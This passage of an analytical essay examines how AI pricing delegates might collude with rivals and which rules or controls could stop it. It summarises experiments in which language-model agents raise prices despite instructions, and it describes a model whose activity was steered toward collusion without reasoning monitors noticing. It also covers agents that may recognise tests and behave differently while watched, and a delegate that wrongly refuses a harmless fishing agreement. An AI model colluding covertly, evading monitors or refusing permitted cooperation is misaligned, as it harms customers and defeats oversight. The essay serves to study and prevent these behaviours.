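Their example has two people on an island. Robinson collects 10 units of water and Friday 10 coconuts, and each values a bundle at the square root of the product of its water and coconuts. If both bring everything to market, each ends up with 5 of each good, a bundle worth 5. Robinson can do better by hiding 8 units of water. Water then looks scarce, and Friday trades 5 coconuts for one unit. Robinson's bundle is now worth 6.7 and Friday's 2.2. If both hide 8 units, each bundle is worth only 3, so this is a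 prisoner's dilemma in which holding goods back is cheating.

Esposito and Pessina solve it with an inspector, Robina, who can watch only one of the two at a time and keeps any hidden goods she finds. By their calculation, hiding then pays exactly as well as honesty, so a norm against hiding is enough to make honesty the better choice. (They calculate the value of a hider's average bundle. Averaging the values of the possible bundles instead gives 4.5 for hiding and 5 for honesty, so honesty would pay more even without the norm.) Kantians wouldn't need an inspector, because each would ask what both should do and bring everything to market.

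The same reasoning works for the two sellers if there are many markets like theirs. Suppose society consists of ten equal groups. Each group owns one industry with two sellers and buys a tenth of what every industry makes. If one group's industry forms a cartel, the group gains 4 in profit and loses 1.4 as a customer, for a net gain of 2.6. If all ten industries form cartels, each group gains 4 and loses 14, for a net loss of 10. A Kantian group that asks what it would like every industry to do will therefore reject cartels. If it could choose any output, it would want every seller to supply 6, because it gets back as profit whatever it pays as a customer, so only the total surplus matters to it.

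This repair gives buyers an action and doesn't require anyone to care about others, so it is the closest of the four to Roemer's original idea. Its weakness is that it assumes equal groups. When every industry moves from competition to a cartel, profits rise by 4 per industry and consumer surplus falls by 14. A person therefore benefits if their share of all profits is more than 3.5 times their share of all consumption. For example, someone with 4% of profits and 1% of consumption would gain 0.16 in profits and lose 0.14 in consumer surplus per industry.

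The threshold is even lower if sellers can choose to cut output only slightly. Someone with a ratio of exactly 2 would prefer every seller to supply 4, the Nash output, and anyone with a higher ratio would prefer less. Share ownership is usually more concentrated than spending, so the people with the most influence over pricing delegates may be the ones for whom the argument fails. People who own no shares have good reason to reject cartels, but their delegates don't set prices.

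Esposito and Pessina also argue that the rule should tell producers to serve their own consumers rather than maximise total welfare. In their island example, both versions recommend the same conduct. They prefer the consumer version because people can state it as a norm of reciprocity, close to the Golden Rule: I put my customers first, and those who sell to me do the same. This is a plausible reason the norm might last, but it depends on people selling about as much as they buy.

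### A lottery over roles

Roemer deals with unequal positions in a different way. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a dollar between the two of them. There is no common action, since only the dictator acts. Roemer adds a first step in which a coin toss picks the dictator. Before the toss the players are in the same position, so each can ask how they would like whichever of them wins to divide the money. A player who would keep x has an expected utility of

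½u(x) + ½u(1 − x),

where u(x) is the value the player places on an amount x. If the players are risk-averse, meaning that each extra cent matters less to them than the last, the best choice is an equal split. If they are risk-neutral, all splits are equally good.

If a lottery assigned four people to the roles of the two sellers and two equally keen customers, each person's expected payoff would be a quarter of total surplus. That quarter is 13.5 if the sellers supply 3 units each, 16 if they supply 4 and 18 if they supply 6. Risk-neutral people would therefore choose 6 units per seller, for a total output of 12 and a price of zero. Risk-averse people would want to leave the sellers some profit. If they value an amount of money at its square root, they would choose about 4.7 units per seller, which is still better for customers than competition between the two sellers.

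This repair doesn't rule out the bidding ring from the earlier example. The ring only moves money from the painting's owner to the bidders, so a risk-neutral person who might turn out to be any of the three is indifferent to it. Every risk-averse person would vote for it, because it divides the same total more evenly. Competition gives Ann 2, Ben nothing and the owner 8, while the ring gives them 5, 3 and 2. The test counts only the gains from this one sale and leaves out whatever else each person has.

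The lottery is also imaginary. A seller's delegate knows that it acts for a seller, and Roemer expects people to use his rule when they recognise that they are in the same boat. Even a real lottery may not have much influence once people know their roles. Roemer discusses the trust game, in which two players start with equal amounts and draw lots to decide who goes first. The first player can send money to the second, which is multiplied on the way, and the second can then send some back. A Kantian would want the first player to send everything and the second to return half of their combined wealth. If each starts with 10 and gifts triple, the second player would have 40 and return 20.

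Roemer reports an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and colleagues in which students played 34 of these games. In 11, the first player sent everything. Only three of those 11 players' partners returned the Kantian amount, though nine returned at least what the first player had given up. Roemer takes this as a sign that a fair number of people are Kantian. The result also suggests that many people who gain from their role give back less than they would have wanted before roles were drawn.

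### A weight on customers

A more direct approach is to add consumer surplus to the sellers' objective with a weight w. If the sellers ask which common output would give the highest joint profit plus w times consumer surplus, they maximise

2x(12 − 2x) + w × 2x².

The slope is 24 − 8x + 4wx, which is zero at x = 6/(2 − w).

| Weight w | Each seller supplies | Price | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus |
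|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 17.6 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 46.1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

The fishers who sell at a world price would choose 3 at any weight, so the rule can now treat the fishery and the cartel differently. But a developer has to be careful about how much consumer surplus each delegate counts. If each seller compared its own profit with all of the consumer surplus instead of half, a weight of 0.5 would already bring the price down to zero.

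Choosing w is harder than the table suggests because the right weight depends on the number of sellers. At 0.5, the two sellers do exactly what they would have done as competitors. But total output is 12/(2 − w) however many sellers there are, so eleven sellers with the same weight would also supply 8 in total and charge 4. Competition among eleven would have brought the price down to 1, so a weight of 0.5 can support a cartel among them. To match competition among n sellers, the weight has to be 1 − 1/n, or about 0.91 for eleven.

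If both sellers use a weight of 1, neither earns anything for its principal. If only one does, it can earn as much as it would have in a cartel. Suppose it supplies 6 whatever its rival does, and the rival can see this. The rival's best reply is 3, the price is 3, and the considerate seller earns 18. The rival earns 9, and consumer surplus rises from 32 to 40.5.

| | Rival gives its best reply | Rival always supplies 6 |
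|---|---|---|
| **Seller gives its best reply** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **Seller always supplies 6** | 18, 9 | 0, 0 |

Each seller would like to be the only considerate one. The considerate seller's earnings of 18 also depend on the rival knowing about the policy. If the rival expected ordinary competition and kept its output at 4, the price would be 2 and the considerate seller would earn 12.

This advantage comes from competing in quantities, where one seller does best to supply less when the other supplies more. When sellers compete on price instead, a seller usually answers a lower price by lowering its own. In the price example from *Moral Geometry*, each seller earns 44.4 at the Nash price of 6.67. If one seller commits to a price of 5, its rival drops to 6.25 and the committed seller earns 40.6. If it commits to 7, the rival rises to 6.75 and the committed seller earns 44.6. So a seller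 that competes on price has a small incentive to be visibly lenient towards its rival, but none to be visibly generous to customers.

Published models give similar results. *Corporate Social Responsibility, Profits, and Welfare in a Duopolistic Market* (Breton, Crettez and Hayek, 2021) reviews several in which firms first decide how much weight to give consumer surplus. In a model by Fanti and Buccella, both, one or neither of two firms may adopt such a weight when they compete on quantity, but when they compete on price the only equilibrium is for both to maximise profit. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm find that quantity-setting firms all choose some weight and earn less as a result. They also find that a monopolist can use the weight to discourage new competitors, which would leave customers depending on its continued goodwill.

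Giving weight to society in general may not help customers. In Breton and colleagues' own model, firms care about pollution, so they want to produce less. If customers are willing to pay enough extra for this commitment, the two firms together produce less and each earns more, while customers may gain or lose.

Most of the pricing agents in the experiments chose prices rather than quantities, so their principals could not have counted on gaining from a high weight. Those principals might still accept a weight if the law required it of all their rivals too. In the example, with a common weight of 0.5, each seller earns 2 less than in the cartel and no less than under competition.

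### A veto against losses

The fourth repair keeps the sellers' objective but restricts how they may pursue it. Participants choose the common action they like best among those that leave no excluded party worse off than in a benchmark. With competition as the benchmark, the two sellers may not push consumer surplus below 32, so each must supply at least 4. They choose 4 and earn 16 each. Fishers and senders may still cut back to 3, because nobody outside their arrangement loses.

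The last column of the table below shows what the bidders would do if they applied the same rule with the owner's revenue in place of consumer surplus.

| Rule | Fishers | Two sellers | Bidding ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count participants only | 3 | 3 | Forms |
| Universalize across markets, equal groups | 3 | 6 | Makes no difference |
| Lottery over roles, risk-neutral | 3 | 6 | Makes no difference |
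| Lottery over roles, risk-averse | 3 | About 4.7 | Forms |
| Weight of 0.5 on excluded parties | 3 | 4 | Forms |
| Weight of 1 on excluded parties | 3 | 6 | Makes no difference |
| Veto against losses, with separate play as the benchmark | 3 | 4 | Blocked |

The veto is the only rule here that stops the ring, because it doesn't let the bidders' gain of 6 offset the owner's loss of 6. Principals also give up the least under it. A seller loses the gains from joint restraint but keeps everything it could earn by competing.

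The veto is only as reliable as its benchmark, however. In the fishery with local customers, a veto that uses overfishing as the benchmark would allow a cooperative to restrict its catch in order to raise the price. A moving benchmark is worse. Suppose a delegate compares each hour's outcome with the previous hour's and ignores losses of up to 1% as noise. Consumer surplus could then fall from the competitive 32 to the cartel's 18 in 58 hours without the delegate counting a loss.

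A veto can also block too much. Existing sellers would veto a new shop, so the rule needs a prior view of which losses people are entitled to be spared. Even a legitimate veto can be disproportionate, as when one outsider could block a network agreement that would delay a single file by a second. Letting participants compensate outsiders would solve some of these cases, but not the two sellers' cartel, because customers would still be 10 short even if they received the entire gain of 4. Esposito and Pessina credit the economist John Hicks with a similar point, that taxing away a monopolist's profit doesn't fully compensate consumers.

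### Is this just welfare maximization?

Three of the rules in the table lead the sellers to supply 6 each, the amount a planner maximising total surplus would choose. A critic could say that once the rule counts everybody equally, the Kantian part adds nothing, since the developer could tell the delegate to maximise welfare instead.

Roemer credits Brekke and colleagues (2003) with the idea behind his simple equilibrium, but in their version people ask which action would maximise social welfare if everyone took it. Roemer's players consider only their own payoffs. He says this difference may seem not to matter when everyone has the same preferences, but becomes crucial when they don't. Giving customers a weight moves his rule back towards the version he rejected, because it brings in the concern for others that he wanted to do without.

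The two approaches still differ when someone doesn't follow the rule. Suppose the rival supplies only 3 units. A delegate that maximises total surplus, taking the rival's output as given, would supply 9 and bring the price down to zero. A delegate that follows the universalization rule with a weight of 1 would supply 6, the amount it would want both to supply. The price would then be 3, and its principal would earn 18. This delegate supplies its own share but doesn't make up for the rival's shortfall, which is worse for customers than the first delegate's choice but much more acceptable to the principal.

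Another reply is that a concern for outsiders is easier to check if it stays separate from the principal's own goals. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) observes that an agent's payoffs can include such concerns, but that keeping them explicit may matter for building agents. An auditor can read a weight of 0.5 in a delegate's settings, but would find it much harder to locate the same concern inside a learned payoff function.

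However, I find no good reply to the objection in the extreme case. When sellers are identical and all comply, a weight of 1 is the same policy as welfare maximization, and it earns the principals nothing. Few firms would deploy a delegate like that. This collapse into welfare maximization is less of a problem for the veto, which never involves adding one person's gain to another's loss, and for the argument across markets, where people still consult only their own interests.

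### One action, two descriptions

"Do what you would want everyone to do" also depends on what counts as doing the same thing. The philosopher David Lewis gave an example in 1969. Two people are talking on the phone when the line goes dead. If both call back, both get an engaged signal, and if both wait, nothing happens. If both follow the rule "call back if you made the original call", one calls, the other waits, and they are soon talking again. They are doing the same thing if we describe it as following that rule, but not if we describe it as calling or waiting.

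The wording of the rule also affects sellers. Under Roemer's simple rule, they choose the same quantity, and each supplies 3. If they ask whether they would like both outputs to change by the same percentage, any two outputs that add up to 6 will satisfy them, including 5 and 1. If they ask whether they would like both outputs to change by the same number of units, only 3 and 3 will satisfy them. Customers pay 6 in every case, but a small seller could do badly under the percentage rule and would have reason to argue for the equal-units rule.

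Describing the act differently can also help customers. A delegate that considers "sell 3 units of ink" will naturally think of the other ink sellers as the people who might do the same. If it describes the same act as "join a cartel in the industry you work in", the comparison includes every industry, and a group with equal shares of profits and consumption loses 10. The facts are the same, so a developer or a delegate that wants a particular answer can look for wording that supports it.

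One reply is to have the developer, not the delegate, choose which parties the delegate should imagine acting alike. The developer can write these down in advance, much as Grafton and colleagues make each player's co-movers explicit, and keep a separate list of the parties whose losses count. Someone else can then challenge either list. A developer can also test whether rewording the situation changes the answer. The veto does fairly well on this test, because a price of 6 leaves customers with 18 instead of 32 however the sellers describe their restraint. But the wording can still affect which benchmark seems natural, so the veto only reduces the problem.

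### What a delegate can see

Consumer surplus depends on the most each buyer would have paid, which no delegate can observe. A rule that gives weight to customers may therefore seem impossible to apply to real cases.

Prices and sales are enough to put bounds on the customers' loss. When the price rises from 4 to 6 and sales fall from 8 units to 6, customers pay 2 more for each of the 6 units they still buy, so they lose at least 12. They lose at most 2 on each of the original 8 units, or 16. The true loss is 14, and even the lower bound is three times the sellers' gain. The veto requires even less information, because a higher price for the same product shows that its buyers are worse off.

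The competitive price is harder to find. If the sellers have always restricted output, their delegates have never seen the competitive price of 4. If only one delegate raised its output to the competitive level, the price would fall only to 5, because its rival would still be supplying 3. Costs and demand also change, so a delegate may misjudge whether a high price is due to a cartel or to market conditions. It could use a cautious estimate, but its principal gains when the estimate is too high and so has little reason to correct it.

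A seller's delegate records what its buyers pay, but excluded parties who aren't customers may not appear in a delegate's data. A delegate that shares a network may have no information about the users whose low-priority traffic depends on the spare capacity, and one that negotiates a fishing agreement has no record of the boats that might have joined later. An inclusive rule can protect these parties only if someone tells the delegate that they exist and how its choices affect them.

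## What instructions would keep a delegate's cooperation from becoming collusion?

Besides telling its delegate about such outsiders, a principal can give it some questions to answer before agreeing to hold back:

1. Does the counterpart compete with the principal for the same customers, suppliers or auction lots?
2. What would the two sides hold back? If they are rivals and would restrain prices, bids, sales or territory, the delegate refuses. If they would limit their use of something they share, such as a network, it goes on to the next question.
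3. Who would feel the effects without having a say?
4. Would any of these people get less, or get a worse price, than if each side decided alone?
5. Would the principal be willing to show them the terms?

The delegate agrees only if nobody loses and the principal could disclose the terms. If the delegate can't answer a question, or if the counterpart asks for secrecy, offers confidential data or wants to keep newcomers out, a human should decide. If the delegate refuses at question 2, it still answers the other questions and sends the answers to its principal, who can overrule the refusal.

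Question 2 works like the American per se rule, so the delegate doesn't have to estimate the competitive price. Question 5 is only a backup, because openness doesn't make a cartel harmless and public announcements can even help one. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how container shipping companies signalled future price rises in public until the European Commission had them stop. The delegate should therefore ask whether the principal could show the terms to the people affected, but it should not broadcast its pricing plans to rivals.

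The table runs four requests through the questions, using the payoffs from the two-player example.

| | Two ink shops | A hospital and a film studio | Two fishing boats | Two video services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Keep the price at 6 | Send 3 units over a shared link, not 4 | Fish 3 days, not 4 | Send 3 units over a shared link, not 4 |
| Rivals? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| What they hold back | Price | Use of the link | Output, apparently | Use of the link |
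| Outsiders the delegate knows of | Customers | Low-priority users | Fish buyers | Low-priority users |
| Do they lose? | Yes, they pay 6 instead of 4 | No, they gain capacity | No | No, they gain capacity |
| Could the principal show the terms? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Refuse | Agree | Refuse | Agree |

The first two decisions are right, but the third is a false alarm. The delegate treats days on the lake as output, although fewer days bring in more fish at the same price. Each boat earns 16 instead of 18 until the principal overrules the delegate.

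In the fourth decision, the delegate misses the harm to viewers. If each unit of data carries one unit of video and nobody else sells video to these viewers, limiting data also limits video sales, and viewers lose 14. The delegate manages network traffic and has no record of viewers, so it counts only the other users of the link, who gain. To catch such cases, the delegate also has to check what its principal makes with the shared resource and who buys that product.

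The questions will probably miss collusion more often when nobody makes a request. In most of the pricing experiments, the agents never discussed prices. The principal could also have the delegate apply the questions to its own choices whenever it passes up a price that would earn more in the current round. This would flag a seller that earns 18 when it could earn 20. It would also flag some sellers with innocent reasons, such as keeping a promise to customers about how long a price will last.

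*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) gives some support for a flat ban in question 2. In the paper, language-model agents did one another favours that their permissions allowed, and some of these favours harmed an absent team. Rules that confined agents to their own tasks worked better than rules that only redirected requests. Penalties for harm and feedback about consequences reduced harmful favours without ending cooperation. By the same logic, a delegate that manages network traffic should have no authority to discuss prices.

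### Does it help to tell an agent not to collude?

Researchers have tested much simpler instructions than these questions, usually a sentence or two in the prompt. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, reports a detailed test in the same two-seller market as most of the earlier experiments, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92. Both sellers ran on a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt was tested in 20 runs of 300 rounds, which started near the competitive price so that any increase had to come from the agents.

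| Prompt | Average price | Collusion index (profit) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit and collude | $1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 |
| Maximise profit; the government is monitoring your behaviour | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit; the government is monitoring your thoughts | $1.72 | 0.44 |

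The prompt to collude raised the index by 38%. The prompt to avoid collusion lowered it by more than half but raised the price customers paid. If both sellers had steadily charged $1.90, they would have earned almost the full monopoly profit. They earned far less, so their prices must have been erratic or far apart, which left both sellers and customers worse off. Results varied a lot between runs, and a rough calculation from the reported margins of error suggests that the 38% increase and the higher price are only just statistically significant, and that the fall in profit is not.

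GPT-5.4 did much better. Its average price was $1.55 with the ordinary prompt and $1.47, the competitive price, when it was told to avoid collusion. In two other experiments in the same market, Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, and Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, warned DeepSeek-V3.1 that the market was being monitored.

| Model | Price without the instruction | Price with it | Runs per prompt |
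|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | $1.67 | $1.90 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | $1.73 | $1.58 | 7 |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.31 | $1.04 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.55 | $1.47 | 20 |

Only GPT-5.4 ended up at the competitive price. GPT-5-mini set prices so far below it that each seller would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit, and few firms would keep an instruction with that result. Keppo and colleagues add that firms may have no incentive to use such prompts, and that enforcers may be unable to check whether they do.

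*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a market where firms choose quantities of several goods. Giving the agents a written constitution that prohibited collusion did not reliably reduce it across 90 runs with six pairings of models.

The results may be mixed because "avoid collusion" doesn't specify what price to charge. A principal could instead tell its agent to choose the price that would earn the most if the rival could never react. Two sellers following this instruction should end up at the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues came closest to testing this when they told agents to care only about the current round. That instruction brought their larger DeepSeek model to $1.47 but took GPT-5-mini down to $1.05, so this wording isn't reliable either.

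The instruction would also work badly for sharing a network. Each sender would go back to 4 units, because holding back benefits a sender only if the other side responds. The principal would have to limit the instruction to prices and bids, which brings back the problem of the two video services. None of these experiments gave the agents a shared resource to manage, so the results can't show whether an instruction against collusion makes agents worse at useful cooperation.

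### Should pricing agents need a certificate?

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that firms should have to certify reasoning agents before letting them make market decisions, because intent can be hard to establish from the evidence. A firm's agents may keep prices high even when its prompt forbids collusion, and their written reasoning may not reveal why.

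To test the second point, the researchers changed the model's internal activity. They found the 50 moments in earlier runs that most raised later profits and the 50 that most lowered them, then calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two groups. Adding this difference while the model was reasoning raised prices to $1.77, and subtracting it lowered them to $1.49. Another copy of the model read the reasoning and put the likelihood of collusion between 32% and 34% throughout. Six other models also failed to detect the change.

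Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, likewise conclude from tests of nine models that reading an agent's reasoning is not enough to guard against collusion. It can still reveal some collusion, since the most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate.

The position paper therefore proposes that firms show how their agents behave. Testers would keep the tests private, change them often, and pair each agent with copies of itself and with both collusive and competitive rivals. Each certificate would cover one prompt template, and a firm that changed the prompt or retrained the model would lose its certificate. Agents would also have to set prices near the competitive level. This last condition matters because the agents in the experiment that were given the definition of a cartel charged more than a monopolist, yet would pass a test based on profit alone almost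 perfectly, at 0.01.

An agent might recognise the test and compete only while it lasts. The paper compares this to the Volkswagen cars that passed emissions tests and then polluted on the road. It suggests looking for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity, because the written reasoning may not show it.

The paper also answers several objections:

- **Simulated markets are too simple.** The paper replies that this would count against any simulation, and that real markets have features that help collusion, such as stable demand and familiar competitors. But real markets also let in new sellers, which these simulations don't.
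- **Humans may collude tacitly, so agents should have the same freedom.** The reply is that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it difficult, and agents may not.
- **Existing law can adapt.** The reply is that courts still look for an agreement, and that high prices alone can have innocent causes.
- **Certification is premature, and better technology or competition between AI companies will solve the problem.** The reply is that firms want agents that raise profits, and that monitoring after the fact works only if there is a violation to see.

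The weakest part of the case is the claim that reasoning agents are predisposed to collude even when told not to. It rests mainly on one small model, and GPT-5.4 followed the instruction. The paper also counts any profit above the competitive level as collusion, but Tran and Yu's experiments cast doubt on that. Still, because models vary, a firm can't know in advance whether its instruction will bring prices to the competitive level or push them up, which is a reason to test each agent.

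An agent that never holds back would easily earn a certificate based only on market prices, but it would then congest a shared network. Changing a model's internal activity carries the same risk, because the researchers chose the direction of the change by its effect on profits, and fishers can have exactly the same profits as sellers. A fairer test would include a shared resource and require the agent to hold back there.

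### Would outside controls also harm the commons?

A principal that profits from high prices may not want its delegate to follow any of these instructions, so some controls have to come from a platform or a regulator. Idowu and colleagues sort the ways people fight collusion into five groups and suggest an equivalent of each for AI agents. Their work is conceptual, but other researchers have tested some of the ideas.

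Sanctions are the most direct way to discourage collusion. A platform can reduce an agent's reward, take away its tools or exclude it. Garra subtracted expected damages from each seller's profit, based on how much and how long the seller had overcharged and on a probability of detection that rose with the market price. The agents saw only the reduced profit, yet the average price fell from $1.73 to $1.51, lower than with the warning alone. In the position paper's experiment, fines set by another copy of the same model made little difference. With three sellers, the average price was higher than without fines.

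Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used published rules that set out penalties and ways to return to good standing. Software checked public market results against the rules and applied the penalties. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

Whether sanctions harm cooperation over a shared resource depends on what triggers them. Damages for overcharging would not affect two users who coordinate their use of a shared network, but a fine for any coordinated behaviour would punish them as severely as it would a cartel. Idowu and colleagues warn that such fines could make agents too cautious to cooperate usefully. A developer can also escape a sanction by deploying a slightly changed copy of the agent.

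Leniency is riskier for a commons because it rewards betrayal. Competition authorities let the first cartel member to confess go unpunished. In Europe, the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way. For pricing agents, Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) in which the first seller to cut its price gets a guaranteed revenue if the others retaliate. If the threat of such a cut works, sellers compete and nobody has to pay the guarantee. In a commons, the same guarantee would protect the first user to take too much, like refunding the fine of a Valencian farmer who takes water out of turn. Agents that drifted into high prices without representing them as collusion would also have nothing to confess.

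Monitoring can help an authority and the users of a commons, but it also helps a cartel if sellers can see the data. A platform could show network use to all users and send pricing records only to an auditor. Idowu and colleagues also suggest random audits in which the auditor replays past interactions under changed conditions, as Tran and Yu did with forced price cuts. Similar software can produce similar behaviour without coordination, so a statistical alarm should lead to an investigation rather than a penalty.

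Changing the market itself is effective against collusion among sellers but can do the most damage to a commons. Idowu and colleagues list sealed bids, delayed information, anonymous identities, a mix of models and a steady flow of newcomers as possible changes. In France, three mobile phone companies avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. When Garra added a third seller that charged random prices around $1.47, the two AI sellers dropped their prices to $1.33, below that market's competitive price of about $1.38. Some of this drop comes from customers having another seller to choose.

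People who share a resource need familiar partners, visible use and few newcomers, which are the opposite of the conditions that discourage collusion among sellers. A platform that runs both a marketplace and a shared network should therefore shuffle sellers and hide their prices, but it should not shuffle network users or hide their usage.

Governance, the fifth group, covers who makes and supervises the rules. Idowu and colleagues suggest that the team that trains a delegate for profit should not also decide what sets off a collusion alarm. They also suggest outside audits, gradual deployment, a way for people to suspend agents, and regular replacement of the agents or their partners. Most of these measures would do little harm to a commons beyond cost and delay, but regular replacement makes trust harder to build.

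People can also agree on limits in advance, so that delegates don't have to negotiate them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that principals who share a resource build usage limits into their agents' permissions. It defines algorithmic collusion as coordination that the shared agreement prohibits. This works if the agreement protects outsiders, but two sellers could write one that permits their own cartel. The two video services could also write a data limit that looks like ordinary network management. A viewers' representative would have to review the agreement before the delegates follow it.
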